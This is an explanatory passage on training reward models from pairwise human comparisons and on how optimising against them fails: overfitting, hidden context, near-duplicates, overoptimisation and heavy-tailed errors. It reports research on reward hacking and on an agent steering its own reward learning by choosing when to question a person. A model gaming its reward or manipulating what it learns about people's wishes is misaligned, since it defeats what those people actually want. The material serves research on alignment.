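The models in the kidney and heart studies could assign weights only to attributes that the researchers had chosen. A reward model is a neural network trained on comparisons to score each output, and it learns its own features from the text. Developers of language models use these scores to train chatbots, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The procedure resembles the machine learning step that Armstrong left open, except that the comparisons usually come from many people instead of one.

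### One comparison, one update

Developers usually start with a language model, remove its last layer and put in a new one that outputs a single number. The network reads a prompt and a response and returns a score r. For each comparison, the training loss is

−ln(1 / (1 + e^−(r(better) − r(worse))))

The expression inside the logarithm is the probability that the Bradley–Terry model assigns to the answer the person gave, so the loss is small when that probability is high. Fang and colleagues point out that this is logistic regression, a standard method for predicting outcomes with two possible values.

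Suppose the last layer receives only two numbers per response, one for clarity and one for length. (Real networks use thousands, which rarely have such simple meanings.) The current weights are 0.2 for clarity and 0.4 for length, and a person prefers the clearer, shorter response.

| Response | Clarity | Length | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 2 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
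| Other | 1 | 3 | 1.40 | 1.08 |

Before the update, the model gives the preferred response a 35% chance of winning, which makes the loss 1.04. Training then changes each weight by the product of the step size, the model's error (1 − 0.35), and the difference between the two responses on that feature. With a step size of 0.1, the weight for clarity rises from 0.2 to 0.265 and the weight for length falls from 0.4 to 0.271. The predicted chance rises to 43%. The update also makes length count for less in every other response, including those to unrelated prompts.

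The loss depends only on differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt, so no comparison links scores across prompts. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) adds that such scores give no clear threshold for an acceptable response.

In the second stage, the developers train a language model to write responses that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. If training finds the best balance, the new probability of each response is proportional to

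old probability · e^(r/τ)

where a larger τ means a heavier penalty. Suppose two responses start out equally probable and their scores differ by 1.39, the gap for an 80% preference. With τ = 1, the model will write the better one 80% of the time, and with τ = 0.5, 94% of the time. The size of the gap therefore affects what the chatbot does, even if the order of the responses stays the same.

Paul Christiano and colleagues applied this approach to deep reinforcement learning in 2017. In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used it for InstructGPT, a language model trained to follow instructions. They found that they could generally train a reward model for only one epoch, or one pass over the data. After that, its loss on unseen comparisons could rise.

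### Why a second pass can hurt

During the first pass through the data, every comparison is new to the network, so it has to predict the result from what it learned from earlier comparisons. From the second pass on, it can also lower its loss by memorising which option won each comparison.

The memorised answers are misleading because people usually judge each pair only once. If 80% of people would prefer one response to another, a single judgement puts that share at either 100% or 0%. Even three independent judgements would be unanimous about half the time. As with the ten straight wins for A, the best-fitting gap for a unanimous pair is infinite. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) notes that a barely better response therefore gets the same target as a far better one.

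Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, reproduce the problem with three options whose true scores are 1, 0 and 0. People compare the first option with the second 1,000 times and with the third once. The thousand comparisons give a good estimate of the gap between the first two options. But the fit puts whichever option wins the single comparison infinitely far above the other, and the third option has a 27% chance of winning it.

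A network never reaches an infinite gap, but a finite gap can still be too large. The table shows how the network would predict new comparisons between the first and third options if training widened the gap to 5 points.

| Fitted gap, first minus third | Held-out accuracy | Average loss on new answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the true gap) | 73% | 0.58 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 5 | 73% | 1.35 |
| −5 | 27% | 3.66 |

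In the third row, the network has memorised a correct answer and its accuracy is as high as it could be, but its loss is still nearly twice that of a model that gives every option the same score. A developer who watches only accuracy will miss this kind of overfitting.

### Stopping early and softening the answers

The simplest remedy is to stop training when the loss on held-out comparisons begins to rise. Zhu and colleagues explain why this helps by calculating a single update from equal scores, which changes each option's score in proportion to its wins minus its losses. Suppose the first option wins 731 of 1,000 comparisons with the second and loses its only comparison with the third. The first option then has 461 net wins, the second has −462 and the third has 1, so one lucky win no longer puts the third option on top.

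The second and third options are equally good, but the second now scores far lower because it appeared in more comparisons. Armstrong's first attempt at adding up preferences had the same flaw. The distortion will be smaller with real data than in this example, because one pass contains many updates. But stopping early always leaves scores that depend partly on how often each option appeared.

Zhu and colleagues propose iterative data smoothing, which changes the data as well as the model. After each pass, it replaces the recorded answer with a mixture:

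new label = (1 − β) · old label + β · predicted chance

A recorded win starts with a label of 1. If the model gives that win a 60% chance and β is 0.7, the label becomes 0.72, which a finite difference in reward can match. In the analysis, the model learns frequently compared pairs before their labels change much, while the labels of rarely compared pairs move towards one half before the model learns anything from them.

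To test the method, Zhu and colleagues trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on pairs from a public dataset of chatbot responses. The models began to overfit after one or two passes through the data under ordinary training, but with smoothing, their loss on new comparisons kept falling until training converged.

These results are encouraging, but the preference labels came from a larger reward model rather than from people. That model generated them with the Bradley–Terry formula, so the test contained only the kind of noise that the method assumes. The proof also requires the labels to change very little over all of training, but the experiments replaced 70% of each label after every pass. If the process in the proof ran forever, all the labels would end up at one half and all the scores would be equal, so the designer still has to choose when to stop.

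Smoothing also causes a problem when modelling one person's values. Suppose an AI asks a woman hundreds of questions about food and one about whether doctors should lie to her to keep her calm. She says no, and would say no every time. Because she was asked only once, smoothing treats her answer as unreliable and pulls the two options towards equality. Asking her again would correct this, but smoothing doesn't show which rarely asked questions are worth repeating.

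Another way to handle rarely compared options is to lower their scores in proportion to how uncertain those scores are. Zhu and colleagues tried this in a small simulation and found that the method still overfitted, perhaps because nothing limited the size of the scores. They add that the uncertainty is hard to calculate for a neural network.

One way around this is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and use the differences between their scores as a rough measure of uncertainty. In 2024 Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues reported that ensembles reduce but don't eliminate reward hacking, in which a system scores highly without doing what people want. One reason to expect this is that the models usually learn from the same comparisons. If labelers tend to favour long answers, every model will learn to favour them too, and the scores will agree despite the error.

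### Limiting the gaps

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Whitfill and Slocum used as their baseline, trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that this makes infinite score gaps more dangerous. With an infinite gap, the optimal model gives the losing response zero probability, however heavy the penalty for changing the model. A single judgement can therefore make the regularisation ineffective for that pair. A separate reward model gives some protection because in practice its training stops well before the gaps become very large.

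Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the log odds of a preference with the chance of the preference itself. The log odds go to infinity as the chance approaches 1, but the chance can't exceed 1. For each comparison, IPO minimises

(h − 1/(2τ))²

where h is how much training has increased the log odds of writing the preferred response instead of the other. If the two start out equally probable and τ is 1, the target for h is 0.5, which corresponds to 62% against 38%. With τ = 0.1 the target is 5, or 99.3%. The penalty keeps its force even if every answer in the dataset is unanimous.

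That paper's evidence for IPO comes from small artificial problems with a few options, where DPO overfitted and IPO did not. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) also reports this. IPO's drawback is that it sets the same target for every comparison. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) reports that this exaggerates small differences and shrinks large ones. For example, IPO would aim for the same gap between 101 euros and 100 as between keeping a hand and losing it.

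*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) limits the gaps in a different way. It treats the chance that one response wins as an unknown number with its own probability distribution. The network gives each response a utility and a confidence. The loss adds a penalty, with weight λ, for moving the distribution away from one in which every chance between 0 and 1 is equally plausible.

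For one comparison on its own, they prove that the loss is lowest when the predicted chance of the observed winner is

(1 + 1/λ) / (2 + 1/λ)

With λ = 1, the estimated chance of a win is 2/3, a gap of 0.69. With λ = 0.1, it is 11/12, a gap of 2.40. Someone who started with no opinion about the chance would reach the same estimates after seeing one win, or ten wins in a row. So λ determines how many unanimous answers each judgement counts as. The gap is finite, but its size depends on the designer's choice of λ, just as it depends on the designer's choice of penalty when squared scores are penalized.

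The model also reads a few example comparisons before scoring and adapts to the preferences they show. To test this, Hong and colleagues reversed some of the examples. If 30% are reversed, a well-calibrated model should follow the reversed preference on 30% of new pairs. The table gives the average difference between these two shares, so lower is better.

| Training method | 4 examples | 16 examples | 32 examples |
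|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry loss | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Bayesian loss without the penalty | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| With a constant penalty | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| With a penalty that shrinks as examples are added | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

The penalty accounts for nearly all of the improvement. It did little for ordinary accuracy. On RM-Bench, a standard test of reward models, the Bayesian model rose from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64, while a conventional reward model scored 70.2% with no examples.

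Adapting to examples is closer to what Armstrong wants, since the examples could all come from one person. The model also adapts to preferences that most people would reject. When the examples favoured harmful or dishonest responses, it followed them up to 89% of the time.

The plain Bradley–Terry loss has outlasted most attempts to replace it. In February 2026, *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* called it a standard component of reward models, though many newer systems have a language model write a critique before judging. In 2024, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues described early stopping as standard practice. The Bayesian model is a recent research proposal, tested on networks with three and four billion parameters.

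### When no set of scores fits

More comparisons would fix the overfitting described so far. If people judged every pair a thousand times, the observed shares would be close to the true ones, and the fitted gaps would be finite wherever people really disagree. But the scores converge to the right answer only if people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove what happens otherwise. With unlimited data, the fit finds the Bradley–Terry model whose predicted chances are closest to the true ones, and it gives each pair importance according to how often it appears in the data. (They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.)

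The scores therefore depend on how often people compared each pair. The car buyer's circular preferences (A over B, B over C and C over A, each 73% of the time) gave all three cars the same score because she compared every pair equally often. Suppose instead she compares the first two pairs 1,000 times each and the third only 100 times. The best fit then puts A 0.73 above B and B 0.73 above C. It predicts that she will choose A over C 81% of the time, but she actually chooses C 73% of the time. Collecting ten times as many answers in the same proportions would not change the scores.

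Pukdee and colleagues tested this with artificial data about 16 items. In one version, the choices followed Bradley–Terry. In the other, they changed the choice probabilities so that no scores could reproduce them, but kept the closest-fitting scores the same. The table shows the average error in the predicted probabilities, in percentage points.

| Number of comparisons | Choices follow Bradley–Terry | Choices don't |
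|---|---|---|
| 128 | 6.9 | 10.2 |
| 8,192 | 4.3 | 8.1 |
| 131,072 | 2.8 | 6.6 |

In both versions, the scores approached the same target as the data grew, so their settling down does not show that the model was right.

They also say that Bradley–Terry is appropriate if the dataset looks as though someone had drawn the winners from one pile and the losers from another, independently of each other. The right score for a response is then the logarithm of how many times as common it is among winners as among losers. If a response makes up 3% of the winners and 1% of the losers, its score is ln 3, or about 1.1. A dataset clearly violates the condition if, for example, someone produced each winner by editing the corresponding loser. Researchers have given less attention to how such violations affect DPO, according to *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026).

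Even a suitable model needs training comparisons that cover the kinds of differences it will later have to score. Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them on the same general questions. Another reward model supplied the correct answers, so the results measure agreement with that reward model's choices, not with people's. The model trained on the same kind of questions as the test agreed 82% of the time, while the two trained mainly on safety-related comparisons agreed 74% and 75% of the time. Since each model was trained on the same number of comparisons, the gap suggests that the choice of questions made the difference.

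### Moods the model can't see

People's choices often depend on things that aren't in the network's input, such as who the person is, what day it is, or which instructions the labeler received. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this hidden context. They imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, an American grant for students with low incomes, so the reward model learns to give information about the grant a low score. This helps most users slightly but seriously harms the few who need the money.

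If people compare all pairs equally often and the data are unlimited, the fitted scores provably rank the options by Borda count, which here means an option's chance of beating another option in the set, averaged over all the others.

The same thing can happen with one person. Suppose a woman's evening plans depend on her mood, which isn't one of the model's inputs. She is rested half the time, tired 30% and weary of screens the remaining 20%. The middle columns show how much she would enjoy each option in each mood, and she always chooses the one she would enjoy more.

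| Option | Rested | Tired | Weary of screens | Average enjoyment | Average win rate | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concert | 6 | −10 | 5 | 1.0 | 60% | 0.69 |
| Film | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.8 | 55% | 0.55 |
| Novel | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4.4 | 35% | 0 |

The concert beats the film in two of her three moods, which together occur 70% of the time, and beats the novel only when she is rested, which is 50% of the time. Its average win rate of 60% is the highest of the three, so the fitted model ranks it first. But an AI that has to book something a month ahead, without knowing what mood she will be in, should choose the film, because the concert is usually slightly better than the film but occasionally much worse. The model misses this because it is fitted to her choices, which show only which option she prefers and not by how much.

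**Even an unlimited number of choices would give the same scores, because the error comes from information the choices don't contain.** If she stated how much she would enjoy each option, as the labelers did when they put a price on better answers, least squares would converge to the averages in the fifth column. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for hidden context in general. But the stated amounts would again depend on her habits in using numbers.

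Some hidden context, such as random noise that affects every option equally, is harmless because the Borda count still puts the options in the right order. The order can be wrong when an unseen circumstance changes the value of some options much more than others.

When choices come from two people, or from one person in two moods, the average scores can be impossible to recover. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that for any method of fitting scores to choices, and any size of error, there are two people whose average scores the method will miss by at least that much. For example, suppose one person's score gap between two options is 10 and the other's is −4. The first option then wins 50.9% of their pooled choices. Gaps of 4 and −3.3 also give 50.9%. The average gap is 3 in the first case and 0.35 in the second, but an analyst who doesn't know who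 made each choice can't tell the two cases apart.

IPO has the same problem. It explicitly favours responses with a high average win rate against randomly drawn alternatives, as the standard method does implicitly, so it would also favour the concert in the example.

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest estimating a range of scores for each option instead of a single score. They tested this on a dataset in which some labelers were instructed to choose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. Their method detected the conflict without any information about the two sets of instructions. Lowering the scores of responses with a wide range also made the model much less likely to prefer responses produced by jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training.

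For the woman's evenings, a wide range of scores for the concert would be a useful warning, but it wouldn't show that tiredness was the cause, so the AI would still have to ask her. Learning to include her mood would remove the conflict, because her choices are consistent within each mood. But as with Clara's rule about children and years of life, every circumstance the AI adds gives it more to estimate from the same answers.

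### Counting an option twice

The fit depends on average win rates, so it also depends on which options are in the set. Suppose the AI adds a second novel that the woman would enjoy exactly as much as the first. When choosing between the two novels, she picks each one half the time, and all her other choices stay the same.

| Option | Win rate, one novel | Score, one novel | Win rate, two novels | Score, two novels |
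|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concert | 60% | 0.69 | 57% | 0.52 |
| Film | 55% | 0.55 | 63% | 0.73 |
| Each novel | 35% | 0 | 40% | 0 |

The film now scores higher than the concert, although she still prefers the concert to the film 70% of the time. The film's score rises because she usually prefers it to novels, and the second novel adds another such comparison. Here the change happens to put the best option on top, but with other numbers it could just as easily move it off the top. If her choices had followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, adding the novel would have made no difference.

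Procaccia and colleagues prove that the standard fit is not robust to near-duplicate responses, which they call approximate clones. Near-duplicates are common because language models write most of the responses people compare, and a model's answers to the same question are often similar. Someone could also add near-duplicates deliberately to change the scores.

They propose giving less weight to options that resemble others in the set. If each novel counts half, the concert's average win rate returns to 60% and the film's to 55%. They prove that this kind of weighting makes the fitted scores robust to near-duplicates. They also tested it on answers to a single prompt, judged by language models. Adding near-copies changed the standard fit considerably more than the weighted one.

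The correction requires a measure of similarity. For text, Procaccia and colleagues suggest the distance between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a passage is about. This distance should be small when two responses differ only by a synonym, but it may also be small when two medical answers differ only in the word "not", and a reader would not consider those duplicates. For a utility function over all possible outcomes, the designer also has to decide whether evenings spent reading two different novels count as duplicates. The woman's choices between the novels won't settle this, because she would choose each about half the time whether they were copies of the same book or very different books that she liked equally well.

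## What happens when a fitted reward is maximised

Developers test a reward model on ordinary responses, but then train a chatbot to produce the responses that the reward model scores highest. An AI that used a fitted utility function to plan someone's life would likewise look for the outcomes with the highest scores. If several options are about equally good, the one with the highest score tends to be one the model overrates.

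Suppose a reward model scores every response correctly except for one in 10,000, which is worthless but gets the highest score. A held-out test with 1,000 pairs has an 82% chance of containing no such response, and on average these responses lower accuracy by at most 0.02 percentage points. Now suppose a language model writes n responses to each prompt and delivers the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n sampling.

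| Responses per prompt (n) | Chance that the chosen one is worthless |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% |

The reward model and its held-out accuracy are the same in every row. Only the amount of searching changes.

### An experiment with an artificial judge

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a language model can be optimised against a reward model before the results get worse. Paying people to judge every response would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters instead. They used it to score 100,000 pairs of responses and labelled the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They set aside 10% of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.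 They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

As optimisation continued, the proxy's score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimisation. They measure the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised model and the original one. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is ln(n) − (n − 1)/n. If d is its square root, the gold score follows the curve

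d(α − βd)

where α sets how fast the score rises at first and β how strongly overoptimisation pulls it down. The slope, α − 2βd, reaches zero at d = α/(2β), where the score peaks at α²/(4β). At twice that distance the gain is gone, and beyond it the optimised model does worse than the original. The table uses the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.25, which put the peak at d = 2, or about 147 responses per prompt.

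| Responses per prompt (n) | Distance d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 0.38 |

Gao and colleagues chose the formula from results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. For reinforcement learning, d(α − β · ln d) fits better. Reinforcement learning moves much further from the original model for the same gain, so a safe divergence for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other.

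One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| n | Answer with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A borehole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Single prompts don't follow the average curve closely. The gold model also makes mistakes, such as scoring the pothole above the sponge, and the experiment counts them as correct. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want. With human labels, that gap would add to the overoptimisation they measured.

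### Why the true score falls

Random noise explains part of the gap between the two scores. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and the noise are normally distributed with the same spread. A response with a proxy score 4 points above average then has an expected true score only 2 points above average. Halving every score's distance from the average would correct this estimate, but the same response would still rank first. A penalty that only shrinks all the scores in this way therefore doesn't protect against over-optimisation.

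Noise of this kind slows the rise in the true score but can't reverse it, since a higher proxy score still means a higher true score on average. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the training data. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the proxy will learn to reward length, and optimisation will produce answers far longer than any that were labelled. Similarly, the woman's fitted dislike of dark alleys might predict all her choices about walking home and still score a life spent indoors highest.

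More data helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than chance. Repeating 2,000 comparisons four times didn't change the gold score, whereas 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially. Larger proxies also reached higher peak gold scores. Proxies with the same held-out loss seemed about equally robust to optimisation, though Gao and colleagues call this evidence weak. If the pattern holds, held-out loss can help a developer choose between reward models, but it doesn't show where the peak is.

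A penalty on divergence from the starting model during reinforcement learning had the same effect as stopping early. It limited how far the model moved, but didn't raise the gold score at any given distance.

### Results with newer models

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and tested them on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 responses to choose from. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached at any n.

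This peak grew roughly in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, against 57% for a straight line. The plain logarithm of M explained 99.0%, so the steeply diminishing returns are more certain than the exact formula. Similar curves fitted the results when the researchers added noise that reversed about a third of the labels.

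If the √(ln M) curve continued, repeating the improvement gained between 600 and 300,000 comparisons would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. At ten seconds per answer, one person would need 833 hours for the first 300,000. So for one person's utility function, just asking more questions is a poor defence against overoptimisation.

Aouad and colleagues also use a simplified model with independent, normally distributed rewards to derive a limit on the gain. In that model, the divergence a developer can usefully allow grows only with the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons. Their labels again came from a reward model, and they leave tests with human preferences and full policy training to future work.

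*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that direct preference optimisation and related methods deteriorate in a similar way at high divergence. According to *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), a model with 6.9 billion parameters overoptimised less than one with 1 billion under such methods. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), which studies reward models that write out a verdict with reasons, notes that earlier evaluations already distinguish a reward model's accuracy on a fixed test from the performance of the system trained with it.

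### A good fit and a bad choice

More comparisons can make a fit more accurate without making its top choice any better. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves this even when people choose exactly as the Bradley–Terry model predicts and the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, with weights of limited size. The standard fit's error, measured on the kinds of pairs in the data, then shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons. Yet for some problems, always choosing the option with the highest fitted score loses at least 0.1 points of true reward on average, however many comparisons there are.

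In the earlier example with true scores of 1, 0 and 0, the third option has a 27% chance of winning its only comparison and getting the highest fitted score. Choosing it then loses one point, so the average loss is about 0.27. Comparing the first two options a million times would make the fit more accurate on almost every pair in the data, but the average loss would stay the same.

The remedy in the proof is to choose by a pessimistic estimate, which is each option's score minus a margin for uncertainty. The third option's score rests on one answer, so its margin is very large and the first option wins. The loss then shrinks as the data grow, provided the comparisons cover the best option well enough. If the third option had really been the best, this method would probably not have chosen it.

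### Light and heavy tails

Developers usually add a penalty for diverging from the original model, hoping that responses close to that model's won't exploit the reward model's errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that whether this works depends on how common extreme errors are. The paper treats the fitted score as the sum of true utility and an error. An error distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of an error larger than t falls more slowly than any exponential curve as t grows. The normal distribution has a light tail.

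Suppose the errors start out normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.73, and an optimiser raises their average from 0 to 10. This takes a divergence of at least 10² / (2 · 1.73²), or about 16.7, which is as much as best-of-n sampling produces with roughly 47 million responses.

Now suppose the errors have the same standard deviation but follow Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has a heavy tail. The optimiser can leave most responses alone and produce a few with enormous errors. If q is the original chance of an error above t, and p is the new chance, the divergence is

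p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The table shows three ways to reach the same average error of 10.

| Errors above t = | Share of responses (p) | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.7% | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 0.67% | 0.097 |
| 10,000 | 0.067% | 0.013 |

The more extreme the errors, the less divergence the optimiser needs, and the amount can be arbitrarily small. A heavier penalty therefore doesn't rule out such policies. The average score rises by 10, but if the large errors are unrelated to true quality, the responses are no better than before.

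Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. They also prove that weakening the penalty raises true utility without limit if error and utility are independent, both have light tails, and utility has no upper limit. For example, if error and utility are both normal with a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring policy at a divergence of 4 raises the score by 4 points, 2 of which are true utility.

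The evidence on actual reward models is fairly reassuring. Kwa and colleagues tested two, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found scores consistent with light tails. They also searched for text that the larger model would score very highly. If 1% of outputs were the highest-scoring text they found, the divergence would be 13.35 and the average score would rise by less than 0.03. However, they could search only a tiny part of all possible texts, and light-tailed scores suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed too.

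Light tails alone can't explain Gao's results, in which the true score fell. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in those results weren't independent of quality. In one of their examples, a model scores very good and very bad responses exactly, but makes large random errors on responses within one standard deviation of the average. The highest scores then go mostly to mediocre responses. No matter how strict the selection is, the average true quality of the selected responses stays less than one standard deviation above the overall average.

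Limiting the scores to a fixed range would remove the heavy tail, but it can misrepresent what someone wants. If a person's utility function reaches its maximum when an AI saves one life, saving a thousand gets the same score.

### Would a rough approximation exclude disasters?

Armstrong argues that a very intelligent AI with only a rough approximation of the utility function he defines would still avoid disasters that people recognise at once. The two functions might assign very different values to the same world, but the world that scores highest under the approximation should still rank high under the function he defines.

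The table gives invented scores for four lives an AI could arrange for someone.

| Life | Defined utility | Approximation 1 | Approximation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close friends and some pain | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| Comfortable but dull | 80 | 30 | 80 |
| No human contact | −1,000 | −300 | −1,000 |
| Permanent sedation | −900 | −200 | 110 |

Approximation 1 gives every life the wrong score, with an average error of 373 points, but the best life still scores highest. This supports Armstrong's point that numerical closeness isn't essential. Approximation 2 gives three of the four lives the correct score and has a smaller average error of 253 points, but sedation scores highest.

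The loss from maximising the approximation can't exceed the amount by which it underrates the best outcome plus the amount by which it overrates the chosen one. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) uses a similar bound, based on the largest error among the available options. Armstrong's argument therefore holds only if the approximation has no large overestimates anywhere the AI might look, which is a much stronger condition than being accurate on average. The definition itself must also rank the disaster low.

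A commenter on the agenda objected that the AI's intelligence is irrelevant if a separate algorithm computes the utility function and gives it to the AI. Armstrong answered that the AI would be told the function's definition and valid ways of approximating it. This works only if the AI keeps using its understanding to correct the scores. A language model may be able to explain that a tornado doesn't hold water, but that won't help if a fixed reward model picks the answer.

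In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study fixed objectives that depend only on outcomes, including scores fitted to human choices. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises such an objective tends to cause a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about the true preferences.

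In their model, an incompetent agent is safe. A robot controlled by an untrained neural network, for example, will probably fall over. But a superintelligent robot that maximises the output of an untrained network may rearrange the world into something that suits nobody. They define a catastrophe as doing much worse than the untrained robot, and their safety threshold lies between these two cases. They also prove that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount prevents catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes, which resembles stopping at the peak of Gao's curve.

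A plain choice between two options conveys at most one bit, so even 300,000 comparisons supply no more than 300,000 bits. Armstrong could reply that his AI would also study the person's brain, which contains far more information about what she wants than her answers do. But the AI would then have to identify her preferences correctly in the brain, which is the part of the agenda he finds hardest. Marklund and colleagues' result is a strong reason not to assume that a capable AI will make up for a rough objective, although they don't show that every real environment meets their conditions.

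### Conservative scores

In his agenda, Armstrong suggests a mild form of pessimism, which gives ambiguous extreme situations a slightly negative value that other considerations could outweigh. This would settle close decisions in favour of familiar outcomes, but in the table above, a deduction of 5 points would still leave permanent sedation in first place.

A margin based on uncertainty can be much larger, but it has to grow with the number of options the AI considers. Suppose a familiar plan is worth 1 point and the AI knows this exactly. It also considers 1,000 untried plans that are all worth nothing, and its estimates of their value have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of these estimates will be about 3.2 on average. Subtracting two standard deviations leaves 1.2, so the AI will usually pick a worthless plan. With a million untried plans, the highest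 estimate rises to about 4.9, and even a margin of three standard deviations isn't enough.

*Pointwise or Pairwise* analyses a pessimistic method whose margin grows as the policy moves away from the options in the data. The method protects against errors on unfamiliar options, but it requires a sensible measure of familiarity. The guarantee for pessimism also requires scores within a fixed range, and Zhu and colleagues note that a neural network may not provide them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes ensembles as a common way to estimate the uncertainty, but the margin will be too small for any mistake that all the models share.

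Caution also has a drawback for a single person. Someone who has never lived abroad has given the AI few comparisons about it, so a pessimistic AI will keep her in her home country even if she would love living abroad. The AI could ask her more about living abroad instead of treating her lack of experience as a reason against it.

### Fresh comparisons

Collecting new comparisons during training lets people judge the kinds of answers the optimiser is currently finding that score highly. If it has started to favour very long answers, people will see them and can reject them. The developers then retrain the reward model and continue optimising against it.

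Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit for reinforcement learning. If the model covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the gold score rises by

β · d · ln(k)

compared with a single round. With β = 0.25 and d = 4, two rounds add 0.69 points, but going from nine rounds to ten adds only 0.11. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances simply add up. The 2026 survey of reward hacking likewise reports that retraining slows overoptimisation but brings smaller gains each time. In the formula, retraining also leaves α unchanged, so it doesn't remove the part of the gap that comes from ordinary noise.

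New comparisons can also serve as a better held-out test. Developers can show people responses from before and after the latest round of optimisation, and stop when people no longer prefer the newer ones. This tests the reward model on responses the optimiser has selected, which an ordinary held-out sample rarely contains. The test works only if people can judge what they are shown. If a plan would change someone's whole life, she would have to judge it from a description before the AI acts.

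An agent that learns its reward while maximising it may also raise its score by deliberately steering what it learns, as *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) shows. For example, it could ask a woman about her ambitions only when she is exhausted, and conclude that she wants very little. The paper proposes that the agent should be unable to push the learning towards a reward that is easier to satisfy. A stronger condition is that learning the reward should mean learning facts about the world that the agent can't influence. The woman's answers fail this condition because the agent influenced them by choosing when to ask.

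## Why simplicity cannot separate preferences from mistakes

Even an AI that knew exactly what a woman would do in every possible situation, including how she would answer every question, couldn't work out from her behaviour alone what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, and argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem.

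One way to explain a person's behaviour is to split it into a reward and a planner, neither of which anyone can observe directly. The reward is a number for each action in each situation, higher for what she wants more. The planner turns the reward into behaviour, and includes all her reasoning, habits and biases. Any reward and planner that together produce her behaviour are a possible explanation of it.

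For example, Nora sets her alarm every evening so she can go for a run at seven, then switches it off every morning to sleep for another hour. The table shows five explanations.

| Reward | Planner | What an AI would do to maximise the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Run 3, sleep 2 | Halves any benefit that comes later, then picks the highest | Help her get up and run |
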